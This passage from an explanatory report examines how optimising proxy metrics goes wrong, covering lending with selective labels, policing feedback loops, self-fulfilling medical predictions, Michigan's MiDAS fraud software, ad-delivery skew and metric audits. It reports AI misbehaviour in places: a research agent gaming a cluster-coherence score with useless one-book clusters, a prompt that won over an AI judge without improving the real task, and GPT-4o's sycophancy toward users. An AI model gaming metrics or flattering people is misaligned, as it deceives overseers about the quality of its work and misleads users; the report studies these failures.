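One of the systems gives each book a series of codes that work a little like shelf marks in a library. Books with the same first code form a broad cluster, and those that also share the second form a narrower one. The agent had to raise a score called weighted coherence, which averages how similar the books in each cluster are:

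0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities at the first three levels of the hierarchy. The agent raised the score by enlarging the codebook, the set of available codes. More codes produced smaller clusters of books that were more alike. At the deeper levels, many clusters contained a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

The engineers noticed, restricted the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. Coherence eventually reached 0.735, compared with 0.348 for the hand-tuned version. But in 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the system never met its targets for coherence, genre purity and typical cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflicted and that no further tuning would help, so an engineer designed a separate processing step outside the model. They call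 the agent's behaviour metric fixation, because it never checked whether the metric was right or the targets were feasible.

This was partly by design, since the agent could not change the evaluation. In the other project, an agent did address a problem outside its score. It found that about 83 per cent of the catalogue had no data that the recommender could use, and it built a fallback from the books' descriptions without being asked. It had statistics that revealed this gap, but no comparable evidence that a tidy cluster of one book was worthless. The study covers one company and one kind of product, and the second project used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the strongest models.

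### Training, selection and prompts

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a general lesson from earlier research: the gap between a score and true quality widens as optimisation gets stronger, and it comes from the score rather than the optimiser's intentions. The method of optimisation also matters, though no method is always safest.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of getting higher-scoring answers from a language model. Training changes the model's parameters. Selection generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Prompt optimisation rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. Wahi worked through an artificial case with five possible answers, each with a known probability, score and true quality. The score overrated two poor answers that the model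 rarely gave. The results for selection follow from those numbers:

| Answers generated | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

As the pool grows to eight answers, it becomes more likely to contain a good one. A pool of 100 nearly always contains an overrated answer, and the software picks it. The user would be slightly better off with the model's first answer, even though the score has more than tripled.

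With training, quality similarly rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Prompt optimisation finished at 0.60, because in this example it could not concentrate entirely on the rare answers. This does not make it the safest method in general. Wahi also tried a score that overrated the model's most common answer, which was worthless, and all three methods then made quality worse. Prompt optimisation cut it from 0.31 to 0.04.

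This example uses invented numbers, so it cannot show how often real systems behave this way. Wahi reports one case from practice, in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt made the model adopt the vocabulary that the AI judge preferred, but the model's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change.

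### Applicants whom the lender refused

A metric can also be wrong about cases that nobody can check. Many organisations have selective labels, meaning they record outcomes only for cases that were decided in a certain way. For example, a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10 per cent. It has lent to only 20 people with short credit histories, and by bad luck four of them defaulted, so it estimates the risk for this group at 20 per cent. The true figure is 6 per cent. Each year 1,000 such people apply and the lender refuses them all, including the 940 who would have repaid. Because it gets no new repayment data about the group, it can retrain its model every year and still estimate their risk at 20 per cent.

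If a lender estimates the risk of default at 6 per cent when it is really 20, it will grant the loans, soon see the defaults and correct its estimate. If it overestimates the risk, it will refuse the loans and tend not to discover its mistake unless it sometimes lends to people it would normally refuse. Its default rate may look excellent even while it turns away people who would have repaid.

The missing outcomes can outnumber the recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled records from LendingClub, an American online lender, for 2012. They cover 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans, 8,644 of which ended in default. The default rate across all applicants would have been 2.2 per cent if every rejected applicant had received a loan and repaid it, and 88.6 per cent if they had all defaulted. Both extremes are implausible, but the repayment records alone cannot rule them out.

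Retraining can even make a lender more confident in its mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a simple model. Suppose every applicant would repay. One feature is +1 for a tenth of them and −1 for the rest, and the model multiplies it by a single weight, which cannot be negative. If the weight starts above zero, the lender accepts only the applicants with +1. They all repay, so retraining increases the weight to fit them better. That lowers the predicted chance of repayment for the other nine tenths, to whom it never lends. If the model were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero and the lender would accept every applicant.

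The example is a deliberate worst case, and a real model with more features would usually drift less. It still shows that frequent retraining is no safeguard against drift when the new data come only from accepted cases.

Standard checks have the same weakness. Research that Liu and colleagues cite found that evaluating credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for the full applicant pool. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a fairness measure based on accepted people's outcomes also misses any disparity among those rejected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that in bail decisions, recorded outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, because nobody learns whether a person held in jail would have stayed out of trouble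 if released.

Banks have long tried to make up for these missing outcomes by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, which they call reject inference. In a test on synthetic data in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), one such method recovered a little over a fifth of the performance lost to missing outcomes. But *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and argues that the data do not contain the information such a correction needs. It also cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that over repeated retraining these methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases a model finds, collapses.

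### Patrols and recorded crime

A lender's decisions leave data out. Police decisions can also add misleading data, because officers record more crime where they spend their time.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but by chance last month's records show 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records five incidents a month that nobody would otherwise have reported. If software divides the patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North gets six and South gets four. They record 30 incidents in North and 20 in South, the same 60-to-40 split, so the software divides the patrols the same way the next month and the chance difference becomes permanent.

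A rule that favours the district with the most recorded crime when assigning patrols widens the gap in the records. If North gets eight patrols and South gets two, police record 40 incidents in North and 10 in South. North's share of recorded crime rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The software's prediction of more crime in North will therefore look accurate to anyone who checks it against the records, even though the two districts are equally safe.

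Information that does not depend on the patrols can weaken the loop. Suppose residents report another 20 incidents in each district. Under the proportional rule, the first month's records then show 50 incidents in North and 40 in the other district, and the gap keeps shrinking. Under the rule that sends eight patrols to the higher-ranked district, the records show 60 and 30, so North keeps the higher rank and the error persists. This example leaves out that patrols may deter crime and that residents may report more of it when officers are nearby.

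Similar loops can arise when software changes what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually alter a user's preferences, and found that optimising its metric too far could harm the user even in this very simple setting. They argue that tests on a fixed dataset cannot reveal such effects, because the people in it do not respond to the algorithm.

### Predictions that make themselves true

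A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a medical model can harm patients in this way while its measured performance improves.

Suppose a clinic treats two groups of 100 patients. With treatment, 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second survive. A model trained on these records predicts a lower chance of survival for the first group. Because the treatment is burdensome, the clinic reserves it for patients with good prospects and stops offering it to the first group. Survival in that group falls to 40 per cent.

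| | Everyone treated | Only the second group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first group | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors in the second group | 80 | 80 |
| Total deaths | 60 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The AUC rises even though twenty more people die, because of how it is calculated. Every survivor is paired with every patient who died, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the survivor had the higher score. All patients in a group have the same score, so a pair from one group is a tie and counts as half.

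- With everyone treated, there are 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs. The survivor scored higher in 80 × 40 = 3,200 of them and tied in 4,000, so the AUC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62.
- Under the new policy, there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The survivor scored higher in 80 × 60 = 4,800 and tied in 4,000, so the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71.

The clinic has widened the gap between the groups, so the model's unchanged scores now separate survivors from non-survivors more clearly.

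Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps every kind of patient, and a clinic reserves it for those with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC will stay the same or rise. The proof assumes that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the clinic previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. They used no patient data, so the work shows how the harm can occur and be missed, but not how often.

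AUC can also fall when outcomes improve. In the reverse of the earlier example, the clinic starts by treating no one, survival is 40 per cent in the first group and 80 per cent in the second, and the model leads doctors to treat the first group. Twenty more people survive, but the AUC drops from 0.71 to 0.62. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen would lose that gain in survival.

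Checking calibration helps a little more. In the harmful version, it would detect that the model predicts 60 per cent survival for the first group when only 40 per cent survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that any model whose use changes patients' outcomes will lose calibration, whether the change is good or bad. If the clinic then retrains the model on the new outcomes, the model will correctly predict 40 per cent survival and look well calibrated again, while the first group still goes without treatment.

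As an example from practice, Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which doctors use partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest*, a review of prediction models, names self-fulfilling prophecy as a general limitation of prognosis research. If doctors withdraw life support because a score is bad, the patient's death confirms the score, and nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered.

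Such scores can be wrong about most of the people they flag. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which concerns deaths in neurological intensive care, nearly 70 per cent of the patients whom the model classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. The paper says that nobody should use its threshold to limit treatment. If a hospital did so, some patients who would otherwise have survived could die, and their deaths would count as correct predictions.

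### When a proxy is safe to optimise

These problems do not affect every metric. Weather forecasters can safely work to reduce their errors, because a forecast does not change whether it rains and everyone finds out the next day. An automated decision system is in a similar position if it records outcomes for every case and its decisions have little influence on them. Selective labels and self-fulfilling predictions then cause little trouble, and the remaining risk depends on what kind of errors the proxy contains.

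Some errors are harmless. Wahi notes that a score which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no damage. Random errors can be tolerable too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting ever higher scores raises the expected goal without limit if the goal has no upper bound, errors are independent of it, and very large errors are sufficiently rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a related, benign situation in which the metric becomes a weaker and weaker guide to which case is better among the very highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. The employer with normal errors is in this position and can keep hiring the top scorers.

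A flawed proxy can be useful if a system optimises it only to a limited degree. In Wahi's example, choosing among eight answers more than doubled true quality, and only much heavier selection undid the gain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the system optimising it is sufficiently constrained, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and degree of constraint exist, but an organisation still has to find them by measuring the goal itself as it optimises harder.

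A metric is also safer if the only practical way to raise it is to do what the organisation wants. Amazon's other recommender had roughly this kind of metric, which measured how often a customer's actual next purchase was among six suggested books. The agents raised it from 3.79 to 6.90 per cent on the best day, and the average over 11 test dates was 6.18 per cent, so most of the gain was real by that measure. A higher score may not mean that customers are better served, because seeing the suggestions also influences what they buy next. Chandran and colleagues had tested the recommender only on past purchases, and a pilot with live customers was still under way.

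## How errors go unnoticed when no person uses the system

People usually discover an error in an automated decision system when a user doubts an output, someone the decision is about complains, an outsider tests the system, or a change in a monitored number sets off an alarm. Each of these depends on conditions that may not hold when the system's output triggers action directly.

| How the error comes to light | What this requires | What is left without users |
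|---|---|---|
| A user's doubt | Someone sees the output in time and knows something the software does not | Nothing |
| A decision subject's complaint | The person knows about the decision, suspects a mistake and can reach somebody able to correct it | Complaints that arrive after the harm, if at all |
| An outside test | Testers can see past cases and have a separate way to judge them | The same test, if somebody thinks to run it |
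| An alarm | The error changes a number that the operator watches | The same alarm, for errors that somebody anticipated |

Removing users also makes complaints less informative. Suppose a caseworker stops a family's payment on the software's advice, and the mother rings to say she never worked for the employer on file. After three such calls in a week, the caseworker will probably suspect the employer data. If the software stops the payments itself, the calls go to helpline staff who made none of the decisions, and each call looks like a separate dispute.

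### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which processed benefit claims and looked for fraud. The opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, fixed chains of rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. A fraud case could go through these steps without any human involvement:

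1. The software found a discrepancy between an employer's wage reports and a claimant's own statements.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
3. If no answer came within 14 days by post or 10 days online, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
4. If the claimant did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even when the person said that any mistake was unintentional.
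5. It demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collecting the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps, but the software often did them on its own, usually at night. In one claimant's file, the entries that closed her cases came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

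A finding of fraud requires intent, and the court noted that MiDAS was not programmed to determine intent. MiDAS used an unanswered form as a proxy, which has poor construct validity because people also fail to answer forms that they never received or did not understand.

Another rule, income spreading, could itself create the discrepancy. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. For the other six weeks she truthfully reports no earnings and receives $362 a week in benefits. Her employer reports $9,100 for the quarter. The software divides this by 13 and credits her with $700 in every week, including the six in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden $4,200 in wages. She would have to repay $2,172 in benefits and pay a penalty of $8,688.

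The agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, shows the same pattern. The agency stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, and it demanded $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case does not show that the accusation was false. But few people earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks in a row, and identical weekly figures are what averaging would produce.

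Some of these rules came from a consulting firm, CSG, which advised the agency to spread earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. That hesitation had worked as an informal threshold for finding fraud, and removing it was a value choice about how bad a false accusation is. CSG did recommend that an examiner review each decision and that the questionnaire make clear that answering was required, but the agency adopted neither safeguard. Its new form did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

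According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the relevant information. An examiner who opened an incomplete file might have asked why information was missing.

### Why appeals came late

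Claimants had a right to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline. The agency could look back several years and accuse people who had long since found work and had no reason to check an unemployment account. It sent letters to old addresses, and its emails told people to log in without indicating that anything important was waiting. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, said she first heard of her case when the tax authorities diverted her refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017, more than two years after the finding.

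Several letters addressed to Kristen Mendyk came back as undeliverable while the agency was taking money from her wages. A returned letter is evidence that someone may not know about an accusation, but the software treated the lack of a reply as if the person had read the letter and chosen not to respond.

FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had begun to grow before MiDAS started. A lawyer told the station that claimants took time off work for hearings and learned on arrival that their cases had been dismissed. The dismissals spared the claimants, but also meant that no judge examined the rule behind the accusations.

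The courts have not agreed on how badly the process treated people. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). It noted that the agency had sent questionnaires and notices to the four remaining claimants, who lost money only months or years later. The court held that the forms had broken no clearly established law, but it did not decide whether they were constitutional. There is also some evidence against the claimants. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails, and Hyon Pak accepted that someone, possibly his wife, had opened his account on the day the notices arrived.

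Appeals would have been a poor way to detect a fault in the software even if every notice had been legally adequate. According to the agency's figures, appeals resolved 4,955 of these fraud cases and 62,784 went unchallenged, so about 7 per cent reached anyone who could overturn them.

People who handled many cases could see the pattern more easily. Michigan Public (2015) interviewed a claimants' advocate named Gray, who had noticed a jump in accusations around the time the system was introduced and called it "robo-fraud". The agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Managers had access to that number too, but a rise in fraud findings can mean either that the software is catching more fraud or that it is accusing more honest people.

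### Penalty income that looked like success

According to IEEE Spectrum, the agency soon declared MiDAS a huge success, saying it had come in on time and under budget and had found fraud the old system missed. The project was also meant to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff.

None of these measures distinguishes a correct accusation from a false one. Each false finding added one to the count of fraud cases, and if the person paid, it also added to penalty income. The share of findings that a second examiner would reverse does depend on the quality of the decisions, but the agency did not publish that figure until the system had been running for three years.

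*Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for the state legislature, gives the yearly income of the fund that received the penalties.

| Fiscal year | Income | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | $26.7 million | $35.1 million |
| 2013–14 | $29.4 million | $63.5 million |
| 2014–15 | $47.7 million | $110.0 million |
| 2015–16 | $61.0 million | $159.5 million |
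| 2016–17 | $31.2 million | $159.9 million |

The agency's fund held $3.1 million in 2011, two years before MiDAS, and had reached $35.1 million by the time MiDAS launched. IEEE Spectrum repeats a popular but mistaken account that the fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Income had been rising since 2010, and the balance grew quickly partly because the state spent only about $1 million a year from the fund. The fund also takes in penalties and interest from employers. Gielczyk says that nobody knows how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused.

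Still, income more than doubled between the last fiscal year before MiDAS and the peak. In 2015 legislators widened the fund's permitted purposes to include job training, and the next budget allocated $15.6 million from it to a skilled-trades programme. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that they later used another $10 million to help balance the state budget. Other programmes thus came to depend on the penalties before anyone had established how many were justified.

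The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* quotes the vendor as saying that people suggested doing so only once the newspapers had made it a big enough issue. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. A class action over the accusations ended in a settlement, which the State of Michigan announced in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

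### What the reviews found

The agency and the federal Department of Labor first re-examined cases that the software had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that they found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93 per cent. The agency then began reviewing cases with some staff involvement, and by May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency published the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

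| Stage of the review | Reversed, software alone | Reversed, staff involved |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 93% of 22,427 | Not yet reviewed |
| May 2017 | No new figure | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| August 2017, final | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

Some writers still cite the first figure rather than the final one. Kohl, for example, applies the 93 per cent error rate to more than 60,000 findings. The final percentages imply about 44,000 reversals among 62,784 cases, or 70 per cent, still an extraordinary rate for accusations that carried a fourfold penalty.

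A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to cheat. In May, it emphasised the averaging of quarterly wages, to which it attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in cases with staff involvement. The Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, and the agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many never did. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency had no evidence of this.

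The gap between 85 and 44 per cent may not measure the benefit of having a person involved. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and investigators may have received the ones with stronger evidence. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, so the phone call or letter may have mattered more than the examiner's judgement. The two groups were also not clearly separated. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, although the file showed the software's label beside each change. The agency's count of cases with staff involvement also changed, from about 28,000 in May to 22,589 in August.

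The 44 per cent figure may be more instructive, because the staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software, including the rule that an unanswered questionnaire proved intent. They could have noticed a mistake, but they would have reproduced it by following the rules correctly.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

An accident in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, shows users doing better. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. Children whose predicted risk of removal from home is high enough get a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close such a case without an investigation.

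After the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores that should have appeared and compared both the correct and the displayed scores with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

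Workers did take the tool into account. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it. But their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated group they visited, against 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the workers' suspicions were often right.

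The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases wrongly shown with the mandatory label, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with the label. The workers therefore seem to have been better at protecting children from missed danger than at protecting families from unnecessary investigation.

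De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the workers' access to other information. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where the correct data still appeared. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The study cannot isolate which of these conditions mattered, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and it used past decisions instead of assigning errors at random.

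Although the workers corrected many individual decisions, they do not appear to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have done so if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, since a worker who knew that a family had a long history would have noticed a zero there. They add that workers might instead have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the records. A user can limit the damage from an error for months without anyone learning that it exists. If the county records only final decisions, the overrides help to hide the error.

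### Why a person in the loop may not help

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alert, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies that found this bias among pilots and in medical diagnosis, and that link it to complex tasks and time pressure. They also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

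People may also correct errors selectively. In Maryland, where human mistakes had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. In Kentucky, judges overrode a bail tool's low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green used such findings to criticise government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a flawed tool and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the staff who use it. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that a form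 of oversight works before they depend on it.

Expertise may not be enough protection either. The causal inference practitioners in the Claude Code experiment described earlier mostly sided with the agent, although that experiment measured influence rather than failure to catch errors.

The Allegheny County case is compatible with Green's argument, since it is the kind of evidence he asks for. The hotline workers had information that the score lacked, experience of making decisions without the score, and permission to disagree with it, whereas Michigan's examiners had to follow rules that determined the answer. An organisation that adds a person to an automated system can check which situation it has created by inserting known errors and counting how many the person catches.

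### What users noticed about GPT-4o

Users who can object may expose a fault within days, even one that an organisation's own tests missed. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

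OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Tests on stored questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it went ahead because of the favourable user data.

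Michigan's automatic findings continued for 22 months, whereas OpenAI recognised the problem with its model after watching usage and feedback for two days. It had completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users also appear to have helped cause the fault. The model is trained to produce answers that score well on a weighted mix of reward signals, and for this update OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. The company notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and no outside group has had the data to test it.

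The same people could supply both the misleading metric and the correction because a thumbs-up records whether somebody liked one answer, while the problem is easier to see across several. If a man asks whether to leave his job tomorrow and the model calls the idea brave, he may well be pleased. He is more likely to see a problem when the model also praises his next three ideas, or when a friend with the opposite plan gets the same praise. Ratings averaged over millions of separate answers capture little of that comparison.

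Researchers sometimes call it user-led auditing when users find faults by comparing outputs and sharing what they see. It depends on people seeing enough outputs to recognise a pattern and having somewhere to discuss it. Developers did this in March 2023, when they reported on forums that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently. In Michigan, a claimant usually saw only one decision, so advocates such as Gray had to assemble the pattern from their clients' cases. User-led auditing also works better for faults that are easy to notice. Users would readily notice a chatbot that flatters everybody, but they might not notice one that gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in poor English.

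### Harms that the people affected cannot see

Sometimes nobody complains about a decision because nobody knows it was made. When a company advertises a job online, it chooses a target audience, and the platform's software then decides who within that audience sees the advertisement. A woman whom the software passes over sees a different advertisement and is never told that she missed one for a job. She is less able to complain than the rejected loan applicants in the earlier discussion of selective labels, who know that they applied.

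In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how Facebook made these choices. They bought advertisements with the same target audience and budget, varied the content, and did not ask Facebook to favour any gender or race. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent White, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85 per cent female, and those for taxi companies an audience that was 75 per cent Black.

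The skew could have arisen because men and women reacted differently to the pictures and the software followed their clicks. To test this, the researchers made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a computer could still process the picture. Delivery remained skewed, which indicates that Facebook's software was predicting from the image itself who would be interested.

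The skew could still have reflected differences in who was qualified for each job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore compared pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where more were women. It found that Facebook's advertisement delivery followed the existing split between men and women, but found no such skew on LinkedIn. A 2024 audit by Imana and colleagues found that Meta, which owns Facebook, showed advertisements for for-profit colleges to a relatively larger share of Black users than advertisements for comparable public colleges.

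These experiments measure who saw an advertisement, not who lost a job or took on debt as a result, and one missed advertisement may make little difference to anyone. But the skew would be hard to find without such experiments. The platform's metrics look good if people click, and the advertiser's look good if enough of them apply. Neither company needs to record what would have happened to people who never saw the advertisement. The researchers found the skew only because they could buy advertisements themselves and vary one thing at a time. Nobody outside the agency could test MiDAS that way.

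### How many known failures were silent

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to estimate how often failures escape monitoring. She collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' reports, company accounts and the press. She classed 19 of them (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

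| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Links between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

The pattern across types is plausible because ordinary monitoring counts the errors an overloaded server returns, whereas a chatbot that invents a refund policy returns a normal-looking answer on time. Air Canada's chatbot did this to a bereaved passenger, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

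The overall percentage deserves much less weight. Bajaj assigned the labels on her own. A second person labelled 20 incidents and agreed with her every time, but this checked only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Failures of evaluation count as silent by definition, and without them the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45 per cent. The collection is also described as covering language models, yet it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999.

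The selection of cases could bias the result in either direction. Faults that an alarm catches within minutes seldom become severe enough to reach a court or a newspaper, so the true share of silent failures may be lower. But the collection cannot include failures that nobody has discovered, which would make the true share higher.

Bajaj also separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a missing check would have caught. A lender with no repayment data on the people it refuses is close to the first situation. Michigan was in the second because, by the agency's final count, an examiner who had properly rechecked 20 randomly chosen findings from the software could have expected about 17 to be wrong.

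## Auditing a metric

Michigan's staff repeated many of the software's mistakes because they applied the same rules. Ordinary audits have a similar weakness because they do not test whether the target was the right one. An accuracy audit compares predictions with the recorded target, and a group fairness audit compares error rates or selection rates between groups.

An audit checks the metric itself, which requires information from outside the system's own tests. Simple checks on a reward formula, like those for self-driving cars, take only arithmetic, but the methods below need more, such as an alternative target or a trial that shows who benefits from a programme.

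### Comparing alternative targets

If several targets seem reasonable, an auditor can train a model on each and compare whom they select. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to measure how much the choice matters. The auditor needs past records that contain every candidate target, and the number of places available. After training one model per target and putting the predictions on a common scale, the auditor combines them:

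score = α₁ × prediction 1 + α₂ × prediction 2 + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For each person, optimisation software searches for the weights that give the best rank and those that give the worst. If someone gets a place under some weights but not others, the decision depends on the choice of target.

Suppose a programme has two places for four patients, and the candidate targets are cost and illness.

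| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.5 | If cost has more than half the weight |
| Q | 0.5 | 2.0 | If illness has more than half the weight |
| R | 1.5 | 1.5 | Always |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | Never |

The hospital can defend its decisions about R and S without settling which target is better. It cannot do so for P and Q.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried the method on a partly synthetic version of the records from the health-cost study, using total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as targets. The patients each model ranked highest accounted for similar shares of costs and illness, mostly within 5 percentage points of each other, but the proportion who were Black varied by more than 10 points. That proportion was highest when chronic conditions had 95 per cent of the weight and total costs had the rest.

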